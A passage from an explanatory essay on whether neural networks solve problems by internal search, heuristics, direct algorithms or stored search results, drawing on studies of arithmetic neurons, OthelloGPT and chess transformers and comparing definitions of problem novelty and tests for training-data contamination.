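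Saparov and colleagues call the method search. It is candidate search only if it rates candidates. A line offers no choice, so suppose node 1 also leads to node 9, a dead end. The network has a set for node 2 that contains the goal and a set for node 9 that does not, and it answers "2". One could call 2 and 9 candidates and the check for the goal an evaluation. But the check only gives a yes or no, and it comes after nearly all the work. Until then, every set grows in the same way, and the network drops none for looking unpromising.

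*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) draws a related distinction between reaching a goal within a limit and minimizing the distance to it. In its construction, a neighboring node gets a positive value exactly when the goal is at most a fixed number of steps away. If the limit is four, a neighbor one step from the goal and a neighbor four steps from it both get a positive value. The training in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* did not favor shorter routes either, because the researchers picked one of the valid paths at random as the correct answer. Spreading through a graph is therefore best classed as a direct algorithm that ends, at most, in a very simple check of candidates.

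The method became hard to learn on larger graphs. In networks with eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the maximum graph size rose toward 50 nodes. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, networks with 60.4 million weights did not consistently need less training to learn the method than networks with 0.9 million. Letting the network write out its steps reduced the number of layers it needed, but larger graphs remained difficult. Saparov and colleagues acknowledged that much larger models or different training methods might succeed. Their networks were tiny compared with current language models, so the failure is evidence about what this kind of training produces, not about the limits of AI systems in general.

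### Rules that add up to an answer

A direct algorithm is correct for every input it covers. Heuristics are individually unreliable, but a network can combine so many of them that their errors mostly cancel out. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found language models doing simple arithmetic this way. They mainly studied Meta's Llama3-8B, using problems such as "226 − 68 =" with numbers up to 300.

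For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to explain most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to a recognizable rule. Some respond when a number or the result lies in a certain range, others to a remainder after division or a pattern of digits, and a few when the two numbers are equal. Many of the neurons directly raise the scores of answers that fit their rule, while others pass information to later layers.

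Suppose a model computes 226 − 68 using three rules. The first raises the scores of all answers from 150 to 180. The second raises the scores of answers that end in 8, which in that range are 158, 168 and 178. The third raises the scores of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, is raised by all three. Each rule helps with thousands of problems, so the model doesn't need a separate entry for each of the 90,601 possible additions of two numbers up to 300.

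When Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. Accuracy did not fall to zero because other rules still favored the right answer. Removing neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply.

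Llama3-8B correctly answered 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions, but only 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. On average, more rule neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, so the errors did not come from a lack of rules. But those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the problems it got wrong, which is not how someone who had mastered long multiplication would fail.

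The boundary between collections of heuristics and direct algorithms is not entirely sharp. A rule about remainders repeats at regular intervals, like the waves in the modular addition network, and no single wave identifies the answer either. But trigonometry guarantees that the waves agree only on the correct sum, and Llama's rules have no such guarantee. Nikankin and colleagues also defined the types of rules by inspection, so they may have divided a more unified method into pieces that people find easy to recognize. Many of these small problems probably occurred in Llama's training text, so the experiment is better evidence of how the rules combine than of how well they work on unfamiliar problems.

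Othello networks are better evidence that rules extend to unseen cases. In the board game Othello, a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and one of the player's own. Researchers trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on sequences of random legal moves, and it learned to predict legal moves with more than 99% accuracy. An interim analysis of the network counted 1,036 patterns of pieces that can make a move legal. Neurons in just three layers reliably detected three quarters of these patterns, even when the analysis counted only neurons that respond to patterns for a single move.

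*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees with at most four yes-or-no questions about the board to describe neurons. In one layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. One neuron in an earlier layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if a player has just moved on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule applies only to those squares and is sometimes wrong, but later layers correct the mistakes.

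Singh and colleagues then removed the neurons for a particular pattern. Outside the center of the board, the probability of the move that the pattern allowed fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do what their rules describe, but without them the network still gave the move a substantial probability in most cases. The researchers concluded that they were missing other mechanisms. Even a complete set of such rules would explain only how the network finds legal moves, which requires no planning.

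### Good predictions without a general law

Researchers can also look for heuristics without examining a network's internals, by giving it a new task that depends on the same underlying facts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in unseen systems almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, which should be easy to learn for a network that had learned Newton's laws.

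The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to find the formula that best described them, and it found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. For one set, the force depended only on the mass of one body and not on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions every time.

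They found something similar in Othello, where a network trained to reconstruct the board often got it wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Probes of OthelloGPT can read the state of each square with more than 99% accuracy, but that does not mean an Othello network will use this information when it learns something new. The test also has a weakness, because the extra training changes the network. A poor result might mean that a general law is present but that this training did not make use of it.

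### Storing the results of a search

A chess network can learn from a program that searches. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how likely each legal move was to win. Stockfish spent up to 50 milliseconds on each of the 15.3 billion estimates, about 24 years of computing on a single processor. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimates.

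Suppose a sacrifice leads to checkmate five moves later. Stockfish finds this by examining many continuations and records a 100% chance of winning. In training, the network receives only the position, the move and this number. If it learns which features of a position go with a high number, it can recognize a similar sacrifice without examining any continuations. Stockfish did the search before training, and the network's weights encode a function learned from the results that also gives estimates for new positions.

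The resulting program was rated 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it could not have memorized most of the answers. It was still weaker than the engine it imitated. When they played in the same tournament, the program was rated 2299 and the engine 2711.

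Ruoss and colleagues concluded that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. Their results show that it can approximate the algorithm's output, but it might do so with very different steps. The designers also built a search one move deep into the program, which runs the network once for each legal move (usually about 30) and plays the one with the highest estimate. They also trained a version that predicts the best move directly.

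Learning from search results does not rule out search inside the network. Leela's policy network learned from them too, and Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in it. Leela's newer network, BT4, also learned from search results, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, which uses the design from *Chessformer* (2026), plays at grandmaster level in a single forward pass. A chess program is called "searchless" if it runs no search around its network, whether or not the network searches internally.

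Unusual positions can help distinguish the possibilities. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network to predict Stockfish's best move. They removed from the training data all positions with extra pieces from promoted pawns or with two bishops on squares of the same color. They then tested the network on such positions, on Chess960 (a variant that shuffles the starting pieces), and on artificial boards with up to 15 knights.

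| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary puzzles** | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| **Puzzles of a kind removed from training** | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| **Chess960 starting positions** | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| **Boards with many knights and rooks** | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network usually followed the rules of chess even on very strange boards, but its choice of moves got much worse. Part of the decline is misleading, because a starting position has many moves of nearly equal value, and a move other than Stockfish's first choice may be just as good. Puzzles are a fairer comparison because they normally have only one good solution, and the network solved unfamiliar puzzles almost as well as familiar ones. In full games of Chess960, it was weaker than engines that search. This fits a stored function whose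 values are less accurate in unfamiliar positions, but a search that relied on a learned evaluation of positions would have the same problem.

### Systems without separable parts

All of these mechanisms might also work together in a much broader system. One alignment researcher objected to the account in "Risks from Learned Optimization", arguing that "just heuristics" could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. The researcher thought training could plausibly produce systems that can handle fairly new domains but do not divide neatly into an objective and the capabilities that serve it. People seem to be like this. They are often unsure what their goals are, and someone who planned to start a family may decide to devote their life to public service instead. A system of this kind could still be dangerous, but nobody could predict its behavior by finding and reading its objective.

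This position is more plausible than it may seem, because rules can combine in ways that never occurred in training. Twenty independent yes-or-no rules can distinguish more than a million situations. Search can also fail in a new domain if its model of that domain is wrong. AlphaZero's designers gave it the exact rules of the game, but a network searching in an unfamiliar domain has to rely on a model it learned elsewhere.

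Another participant replied with a game that seems impossible to play well using heuristics. It uses SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into a string with no known useful pattern. In the one-player version, the player starts with a random string. On each of ten turns, they add "A" or "B" to it and then scramble the result. They win if the final string starts with a 1. Choosing blindly wins half the time. Trying both letters on the last turn raises this to three quarters, and trying all 1,024 sequences of choices almost always finds a winning one. The first researcher answered that the claim was only about realistic tasks, but could not yet define them.

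The disagreement therefore depends on how much new problems have in common with old ones. The same discussion included the example of a child who starts each new kind of logic puzzle by trial and error, gradually learns to recognize solutions at a glance, and goes back to trial and error when the puzzles get harder.

A defender of the generalization argument can also argue that each rival mechanism solves only a narrow family of problems. The modular addition network cannot add modulo 114, and chess networks only play chess. This is a good reason to doubt that any one of these mechanisms could explain how Wentworth's acquaintance succeeded at both shipping books and setting a website's policies.

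Breadth is a weaker reason to doubt that many mechanisms together could solve the problems than to doubt that a single one could. Llama3-8B is a general language model, yet about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were specific to that operation. It achieves some of its breadth by having many sets of rules. A collection of rules becomes less plausible as the number of unrelated problems grows, because each new family of problems takes up more of the network. Anyone who uses breadth as evidence for search should estimate how many separate rules the alternative would need and whether the network has room for them.

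### Tests that separate the rivals

- To test for a direct algorithm, write out its steps, replace the corresponding parts of the network with formulas and check that the answers stay correct. Then add tempting wrong options to the problems. A search should represent some of these options and reject them, whereas a direct algorithm may never represent them as complete or partial answers.
- To find out whether a network that tracks reachable states also rates them, offer two routes that both succeed but differ in cost. Use a network whose training rewarded cheap routes, since otherwise it has no reason to prefer one.
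- To test for heuristics, remove the neurons for one rule and check whether the errors are concentrated in problems to which the rule applies. Then train the network briefly on a new quantity that depends on the same facts, and see whether it generalizes correctly from a few examples.
- To test for stored search results, change the starting conditions or the rules so that the stored values become unreliable. Compare the decline with that of a program that searches using the same learned evaluation. If both decline equally, the test cannot separate them.
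- To test for candidate search, identify a second-best candidate in the activations, suppress the leading one and predict the network's new answer. Repeat this on problems outside the reach of the rules found so far, as the look-ahead in Leela and the competing routes in Sokoban could each exist alongside heuristics.

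## Choosing a definition of novelty

Whether a problem lies beyond a network's rules depends partly on what counts as a new problem. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) points out that an idea can be new to an AI system, to particular people or to everyone. The seven definitions below run roughly from weak to strong, though a problem can meet a strong definition and fail a weaker one.

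### Absent from the training data

On the weakest definition, a problem is new if no training example matches it word for word.

There are 9,000 four-digit numbers, which make 81 million ordered pairs. Suppose a model trains on the products of a million different pairs, or 1.2% of the total. If it then multiplies all the other pairs correctly, its developers can truthfully report 80 million correct answers to problems it never saw. Yet long multiplication solves every one of these problems with only a table of the 100 products of single digits and a rule for shifting and carrying. For example, multiplying 4,736 by 2,958 means looking up 16 single-digit products and adding them in the right columns.

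This definition's main fault is that it counts any new question as novel, even if a familiar method answers it. Success on such questions can rule out a lookup table, but no other alternative to search.

For text, whether a model's output counts as novel also depends on the length of the passages compared. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill and Elazar, 2024) measures the share of n-grams (sequences of n words or pieces of words) in a model's output that never occur in its training data. *How much do language models copy from their training data* (2021) reports that, for models trained on one collection of text, only 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were new, but nearly all sequences of more than six words were.

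### Far from every training example

A stricter definition counts a problem as novel only if its distance from the nearest training example, under a stated measure, exceeds some threshold.

Feng and colleagues used two such measures to keep a model that generates chess puzzles from repeating itself. The first compares written descriptions of two boards and roughly counts the pieces that would have to change to turn one into the other. The second compares the best lines of play from the two positions. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses similar measures and accepts a position only if its distance to every other position exceeds a threshold.

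The two measures can give different results. Moving one pawn by one square hardly changes the board, but it may give the king an escape and ruin a checkmate. Conversely, if one swaps the colors of all the pieces, flips the board from top to bottom and gives the move to the other side, the description of the board changes almost everywhere, but the winning plan is the same in mirror image.

Renaming has the same effect in Sudoku, where each row, column and three-by-three box of a grid must contain each of the digits 1 to 9 once. If someone replaces every 1 with a 2, every 2 with a 3 and so on, and every 9 with a 1, every digit changes but the reasoning stays the same. There are 362,880 ways to assign the nine digits, so a single puzzle has 362,879 renamed versions. A data set that contains only the original includes none of them, and many are far from the original in text, although all are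 at zero structural distance from it.

Surface features can matter to the solver even when the structure stays the same, so a measure of novelty may need to include them. Nam and McClelland (2021), in *Systematic human learning and generalization from a brief tutorial with explanatory feedback*, taught a Sudoku technique to people who had never played. Each person practiced on 25 puzzles that used one set of four digits for the key roles and always had the empty cell in the same place. The test puzzles changed the digits, moved the cell or turned rows into columns. Of 271 participants, 88 had learned the technique by the end of practice. Those 88 did well on the changed puzzles, though some of the changes lowered their performance.

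Distance in a network's own activations would reflect how that network represents a problem. It can differ greatly from ordinary distance. For example, in the network that learned to add modulo 113, 7 and 15 were side by side on one of its circles. But this measure varies between networks and between layers of the same network. The main fault of distance-based novelty is therefore that a claimant can often make the same problem near or far by choosing the representation.

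### Outside the convex hull

One definition counts a problem as new if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. Many researchers call predictions inside the hull interpolation and predictions outside it extrapolation, and expect extrapolation to be harder.

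*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, new samples almost never fall inside the hull. A dimension is one of the numbers that describe an example, such as the brightness of one pixel. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions.

A rough calculation shows why. A point inside the hull can't be more extreme than every training example in any direction. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each described by 1,000 independent numbers. The chance that a new example's first number lies between the smallest and largest values seen in training is 999/1,001, or 99.8%. The chance that all 1,000 numbers lie within their training ranges is 13.5%. An example that meets this condition may still lie outside the hull, because every weighted sum of its numbers must also lie within the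 range of the same sum across the training examples.

Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones approaches

1 if N > 2^(d/2) / d, and 0 if N < 2^(d/2) / d

As a rough guide, the formula gives a threshold of about 51 points for 20 dimensions, 11 trillion for 100, and more than 10^115 for 784.

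Real images don't fill their space evenly, so the researchers also tested three standard image collections. They found the same pattern in the pixels and in the activations of image networks. For ImageNet, the largest collection, they compared test images with a million training images, using a random selection of the 512 activations in one layer. With 10 activations, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull. That fell to 26% with 20 activations and 1% with 30.

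If nearly every test image is outside the hull and networks still classify them well, then being outside cannot indicate that a problem is hard or unusual, so a hull-based definition of novelty is almost uninformative. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the test examples come from the training distribution. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) called computing the hull "ultimately useless" when there are more dimensions than examples.

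For board games, defining novelty as being outside the hull of the training data can be equivalent to the weakest definition, being absent from the training data. The pieces on a chessboard can be described with 768 zeros and ones, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece. An average of different arrangements contains at least one fraction, so it can't be an arrangement itself. Any arrangement absent from the training data is therefore outside the hull.

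#### Replies to the hull result

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the mathematics but objected to the space in which Balestriero and colleagues measured. On a clock face, for example, a point on the rim halfway between 12 and 1 lies outside the convex hull of the twelve hour marks, because the straight line between those two marks cuts inside the rim. If each point is described by its angle alone, the new point lies between two old ones.

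To find such a description for image networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. Eight numbers, or even four, preserved enough of the original network's activations to keep its accuracy. In that compressed space, almost all test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

Compression can also mislead. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and used eight standard methods to draw them in two dimensions. The drawings lost the information about which points were outside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check is better than a drawing because it shows that the compressed space keeps the information the classifier needs, but it doesn't show that the space preserves which points lie between others.

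Bonnasse-Gahot's other finding is more useful for defining novelty. When each image was represented by 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, so they could be compared with those outside. Being inside the hull was a poor predictor of whether the network would classify an image correctly. Distance to the nearest training image was a better one. The network usually classified an image correctly if it was just outside the hull but close to a training example, but not if it was inside the hull and far from any example.

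Others have tried to improve the definition based on the hull. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), which is about where one can trust a learned model, describes an enlarged hull because the ordinary one may be too conservative. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two kinds of prediction outside the hull. If all the known examples lie on a line across a sheet of paper, he calls a prediction farther along the line extrapolation and a prediction off the line hyperpolation.

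Hyperpolation is sometimes possible. Someone who measures the height of a surface along a line might find that it follows cos(√(x² + 400)). They might then recognize the curve as a slice through circular ripples, cos(√(x² + y²)), taken 20 units from the center, which explains the seemingly arbitrary 400. The formula for the ripples is simpler than the one for the slice, and it predicts the height everywhere on the surface.

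This picks out a demanding kind of generalization, but counting dimensions is again a problem. A thousand examples span at most 999 dimensions. If problems vary in more dimensions than that, nearly every new one requires hyperpolation, and if the examples span all the dimensions, none does. Ord suggests extending the definition to the curved surfaces on which real data tend to lie, but then whether a problem requires hyperpolation depends on how one describes the surface.

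### Improbable or impossible under the training distribution

One can also define novelty relative to the process that generated the training data. A problem is new in this sense if it has very low probability under the training distribution or lies outside the distribution's support, which is the set of examples the process could have produced.

Low probability alone is weak evidence of novelty, because in a large enough space every typical example is improbable. If all pairs of four-digit numbers are equally likely, each pair has a probability of 1 in 81 million, including the pairs in the training data.

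Being outside the support is a clearer standard, at least when researchers control the data. Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million of 528 million chess positions from their training data, so that their unusual test positions had zero probability in training. Researchers can also draw test inputs from a wider range than the training inputs. *Positional Attention* (2024) calculates that at most 43.75% of test lists made this way could have come from the training distribution when each list has two numbers and the scale factor is two. With eight numbers and a factor of ten, the share is at most 0.34%, because one out-of-range number is enough to put a list outside the support.

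The fault in defining novelty as falling outside the support of the training distribution is that the same method may work both inside and outside it. Five-digit numbers are outside the support for a model trained on four-digit ones, but long multiplication handles them with 25 single-digit products instead of 16. The definition is also hard to apply to a model trained on text from the internet, because nobody can write the distribution down or say with confidence what has zero probability.

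### A new combination of familiar parts

A problem can also be new because it combines skills that training taught only separately. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built mathematics problems to this definition. In one example, the training problems involve finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

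x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

Sun and colleagues required that every skill needed for a test problem also appear in training, and that solving the problem involve merging those skills rather than applying them one after the other.

They distinguished such compositional problems from two other kinds, following Margaret Boden's account of creativity. An exploratory problem is a harder version of a familiar one, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. A transformative problem calls for a different approach. In their example, the training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which can be done case by case. The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be made from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each. A much quicker method here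 is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, which gives 243 − 3 = 240 for five-letter words.

The compositional definition is weak because it depends on how one divides problems into parts. For example, every four-digit product counts as a new combination if the parts are familiar single-digit products. Combining parts also doesn't always require search. If the wording of a problem indicates which skill to use at each step, a chain of learned rules can solve it. If nothing indicates which of ten skills to use at each of four steps, there are 10,000 possible sequences, and a system that can try sequences and reject those that fail has an advantage. The number of combinations a problem leaves open is therefore more informative than whether its combination is new.

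### Unforeseen by the system's developers

All the definitions so far compare a problem with the training data, but developers can also put knowledge into a system directly. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore distinguishes system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered, from developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

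Test problems can be outside the training distribution even when developers have anticipated them. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes an example, a benchmark of questions about pictures that deliberately used different proportions of answers in training and testing. Most published methods for the benchmark relied on knowing how its makers had changed the proportions. Some, for instance, answered mostly "yes" where "no" had been the common answer in training.

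Chollet also described four degrees of generalization:

- **None:** a program plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible continuation, so nothing can surprise it.
- **Local:** a system handles new examples of a known task, such as unseen photos of cats and dogs.
- **Broad:** a system handles a whole category of tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.
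- **Extreme:** a system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones.

The tic-tac-toe program is a clear case of candidate search, so a system can search without generalizing at all in Chollet's sense.

#### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

Chollet mainly argues that skill by itself reveals little about a system, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or more training data. For example, a table could store a good action for a huge number of situations in a video game and treat each new situation like the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, the table could master the game while hardly generalizing. When a person plays chess well, we can infer broader abilities, since nobody is born knowing chess and the person had to use those abilities to learn it. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, which can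 reach the same skill without those abilities. His objection applies to any version of the generalization argument that starts from skill alone.

To make the point precise, he used algorithmic complexity. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s given t as input. In the formulas below, "solution" means the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill in the test, and "training solution" means the shortest program that does as well as possible in training.

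Generalization difficulty = H(solution | training solution, initial system) / H(solution)

Priors = [H(solution) − H(solution | initial system)] / H(solution)

Experience = Σ [H(solution | system at step t) − H(solution | system at step t, data at step t)] / H(solution)

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the training solution and the initial system together leave unexplained. Chollet's text describes it as the share they "explain", but his formula gives the unexplained share. Priors are the share that the initial system supplies. Experience is the sum of the relevant new information that the system receives at each step of training.

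In one of Chollet's examples, a system has to label points on a line as true or false. In training, it sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the test point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one would have been right. The task has some generalization difficulty because the shortest training solution needs editing before it works in the test.

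Each task then contributes to a system's intelligence roughly in proportion to

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and Chollet averages this over a range of tasks, weighted by how much one values each. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.3, and both have priors of 0.2. A fast learner with an experience of 0.5 gets a factor of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A slow learner that needed an experience of 1.3 gets 0.3/1.5, or 0.2.

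No general procedure can compute H, so in practice these quantities are useful for designing tests but not for scoring real networks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also doubts that intelligence, as intuitively understood, is just efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. That dispute matters little for defining novelty, which only requires judging a success against what the system started with and what it learned.

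A more serious fault is that it's hard to know what developers have encountered. No developer of a large language model has read all its training text, which may contain a method that none of them know. One also has to decide whether a similar situation counts as encountered, which requires a measure of similarity.

### Solved by nobody before

The last definition counts a problem as new if nobody has ever solved it. The unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, met this standard for 80 years. Paul Erdős first asked about it in 1946. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), he returned to it many times, and an AI system eventually disproved it.

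But a problem may be unsolved because nobody has tried it. If someone picks two 40-digit numbers at random, almost certainly nobody has ever multiplied them, yet long multiplication gives the answer. Research problems also vary in how long they have been open. Of the 717 records of open problems that *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collected from papers with substantial AI use, 36 concern problems posed in 2026. The definition is also about what people have done, whereas the generalization argument is about what a network has stored.

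### One chess puzzle under every definition

The table applies the definitions to a chess puzzle that Ruoss and colleagues used to test their transformer. The puzzle's board was not among the roughly 530 million boards in the training data. Repeats are more common in ordinary games because players use the same openings, and 14.7% of the test positions from those games had also occurred in training.

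| Definition | Is the puzzle new? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Absent from the training data** | Yes | No training board is identical. |
| **Far from every training example** | Depends on the measure | A training board may differ by only a piece or two but have a different best line of play. |
| **Outside the convex hull** | Yes, if the arrangement of pieces is new | With zeros and ones for the pieces, no arrangement is an average of others. |
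| **Improbable in training** | Yes | So is almost any particular board from the middle of a game. |
| **Outside the support** | No, in most cases | The puzzle and the training boards come from the same kind of game. |
| **New combination of familiar parts** | Probably | Familiar threats and sacrifices occur in a new arrangement. |
| **Unforeseen by the developers** | No | They trained the network on chess and planned to test it on puzzles. |
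| **Solved by nobody before** | No | The solution comes with the puzzle, and people have solved many such puzzles online. |

People can therefore agree on every fact about the network and still disagree about whether the puzzle is new, because each side has several definitions of novelty to choose from.

### Which definitions the generalization argument needs

According to the argument's third premise, lookup tables and heuristics succeed only on problems like the ones that shaped them. A suitable definition of novelty must therefore exclude problems that are like the training problems in the sense that the same stored method solves both.

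It is too weak to call an example novel because it doesn't appear word for word in the training data, as the 80 million products show. Lying outside the convex hull of the training data and having a low probability are also too weak, because nearly every example in a large space meets both standards. Lying outside the support of the training distribution is a stricter standard, but five-digit multiplication still counts as novel under it. Being unsolved by people is neither sufficient nor necessary for a problem to be novel to a network. A network might well need search to solve a problem that people solved centuries ago, if nothing in its training resembled the solution.

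The argument needs two of the definitions. The first is distance, measured on the steps of the solution rather than the text, so that puzzles with only new names or larger numbers don't count as new. The second is Chollet's developer-aware standard, because a network can solve problems that look unfamiliar by using a method its developers built in or trained it to use. A new combination of parts can strengthen the case if the claimant also states how many combinations the problem left open. For example, the claimant might state that no known training problem has the same sequence of steps as the puzzle under any renaming, that nobody prepared the system for puzzles of this type, and that the puzzle's wording leaves thousands of possible sequences.

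A network could still solve a problem that meets all these conditions by using a rule or a direct algorithm that nobody has noticed in it. The definition leaves this possibility open because requiring that no heuristic can solve a new problem would make the third premise true by definition, at least for heuristics. If novelty instead depends on the training problems and the developers' preparation, researchers can refute the premise for a network by finding a set of learned rules in it that solves such problems.

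## Testing whether a problem was new to the network

Applying either standard to a real network requires knowing its training data, and for most commercial models only the developer knows what that data was. Researchers therefore use several checks, each of which detects only some kinds of earlier exposure.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test problems. A search for exact copies would miss a problem that differs by one comma, so researchers usually ignore punctuation and capital letters and look for any run of, say, 13 words that a problem shares with a training document. They then discard the matching problems or report their scores separately.

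A search for shared runs of eight words would wrongly flag any new problem that begins "Find the greatest common divisor of the two polynomials", because many exercises contain those nine words. A search for longer runs avoids that mistake. But both searches would miss a copy that begins "Which polynomial of highest degree divides both of these?" and uses t instead of x, because the two openings share only the word "of". They would also miss translations. Researchers can find more copies by comparing meanings instead of words, but then they have to decide how similar two problems must be to count as copies.

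If the search of the training data missed copies that the network memorized, the network will probably do better on the original problems than on versions with different names and numbers but the same solution steps. Equal scores on both versions make it unlikely that the network is looking up memorized answers, but it could still be applying a stored method.

Outsiders can't search secret training data, but they can give the network the first half of a problem and check whether it writes the second half word for word. If it does, it has almost certainly memorized the text. Failure is only weak evidence that the problem was new, since a network can learn from a text that it can't reproduce.

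Researchers can also test what a model could do before the stage of training they are studying. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) does this with the puzzle Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 8/4 + 5 = 7. The researchers removed every training puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C, along with the longer forms built on it. They then sampled the original model using up to 512 times the training budget. It sometimes wrote expressions of the missing form, but very rarely for the puzzles that needed them. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on the remaining puzzles by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, and it learned to use the missing form correctly. The model could therefore already write the form before this training, but its ability to tell when to use it was largely new.

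### Problems written after training ended

A network cannot have memorized a problem that nobody had written when its training ended. Testing it on problems written later, such as those from a recent mathematics contest, therefore rules out copies of every kind, including paraphrases, and requires no access to the training data.

Comparing a problem's release date with the model's announced cutoff date fails as a test if the cutoff covers only the main training on text and the developers used newer material afterwards. It also fails if the model can look up answers on the internet. Even without a leak, new contest problems often reuse old ideas.

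A network that has memorized answers scores lower on problems published after its training cutoff. Suppose a network solves 80% of the problems from the year before its cutoff and 60% of those from the year after. The later contests may have been harder, so researchers should also test a network whose training ended before both years. If that network solves 50% in each year, the contests were probably about equally hard, and the first network probably did better on the earlier problems because it had seen them. If the second network's score also drops by 20 points, difficulty explains the whole difference.

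### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Researchers can also take a task the network surely knows and change its rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this in 2023 with 11 tasks for *Reasoning or Reciting?*. The changes included addition in base nine, a version of the programming language Python that counts positions in a list from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops in each other's starting places. The researchers tested GPT-4 and other leading models of the time on the usual and the altered versions. They also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the change. In base nine, for example, one can ask which number follows 18. (It is 20.)

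The models had some success on the altered versions but consistently did much worse than on the usual ones. This suggests their skill depended partly on procedures specific to the usual conditions. The best models of 2026 handle unfamiliar rules far better, and some can play games without being told the rules, as the ARC-AGI-3 results below show.

A drop in performance can also mean that the altered task is harder. Base nine is a good choice because addition is no harder in it than in base ten. Adding two random digits requires a carry in 45% of cases in base ten and 44% in base nine, and base nine has fewer sums of digits to know.

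The errors are informative too. In base nine, 27 + 62 is 100. A model that answers 89 has added in base ten, since base nine has no digit 9. A model that answers 80 has used the right base but failed to carry. Many answers like 89 would point to a habit from training.

A third explanation is that the model converts both numbers to base ten, adds 25 and 56, and converts 81 back. This works for any pair of numbers, but the extra steps make mistakes more likely, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model only recites.

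### Harder problems, new combinations and new strategies

The OMEGA benchmark, the source of the earlier examples of compositional and transformative problems, distinguishes three kinds of generalization. Sun and colleagues wrote 40 programs that generate mathematics problems, so they could choose which kinds of problem to train on and which to hold back. In each experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights, with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems. The table shows how its accuracy changed.

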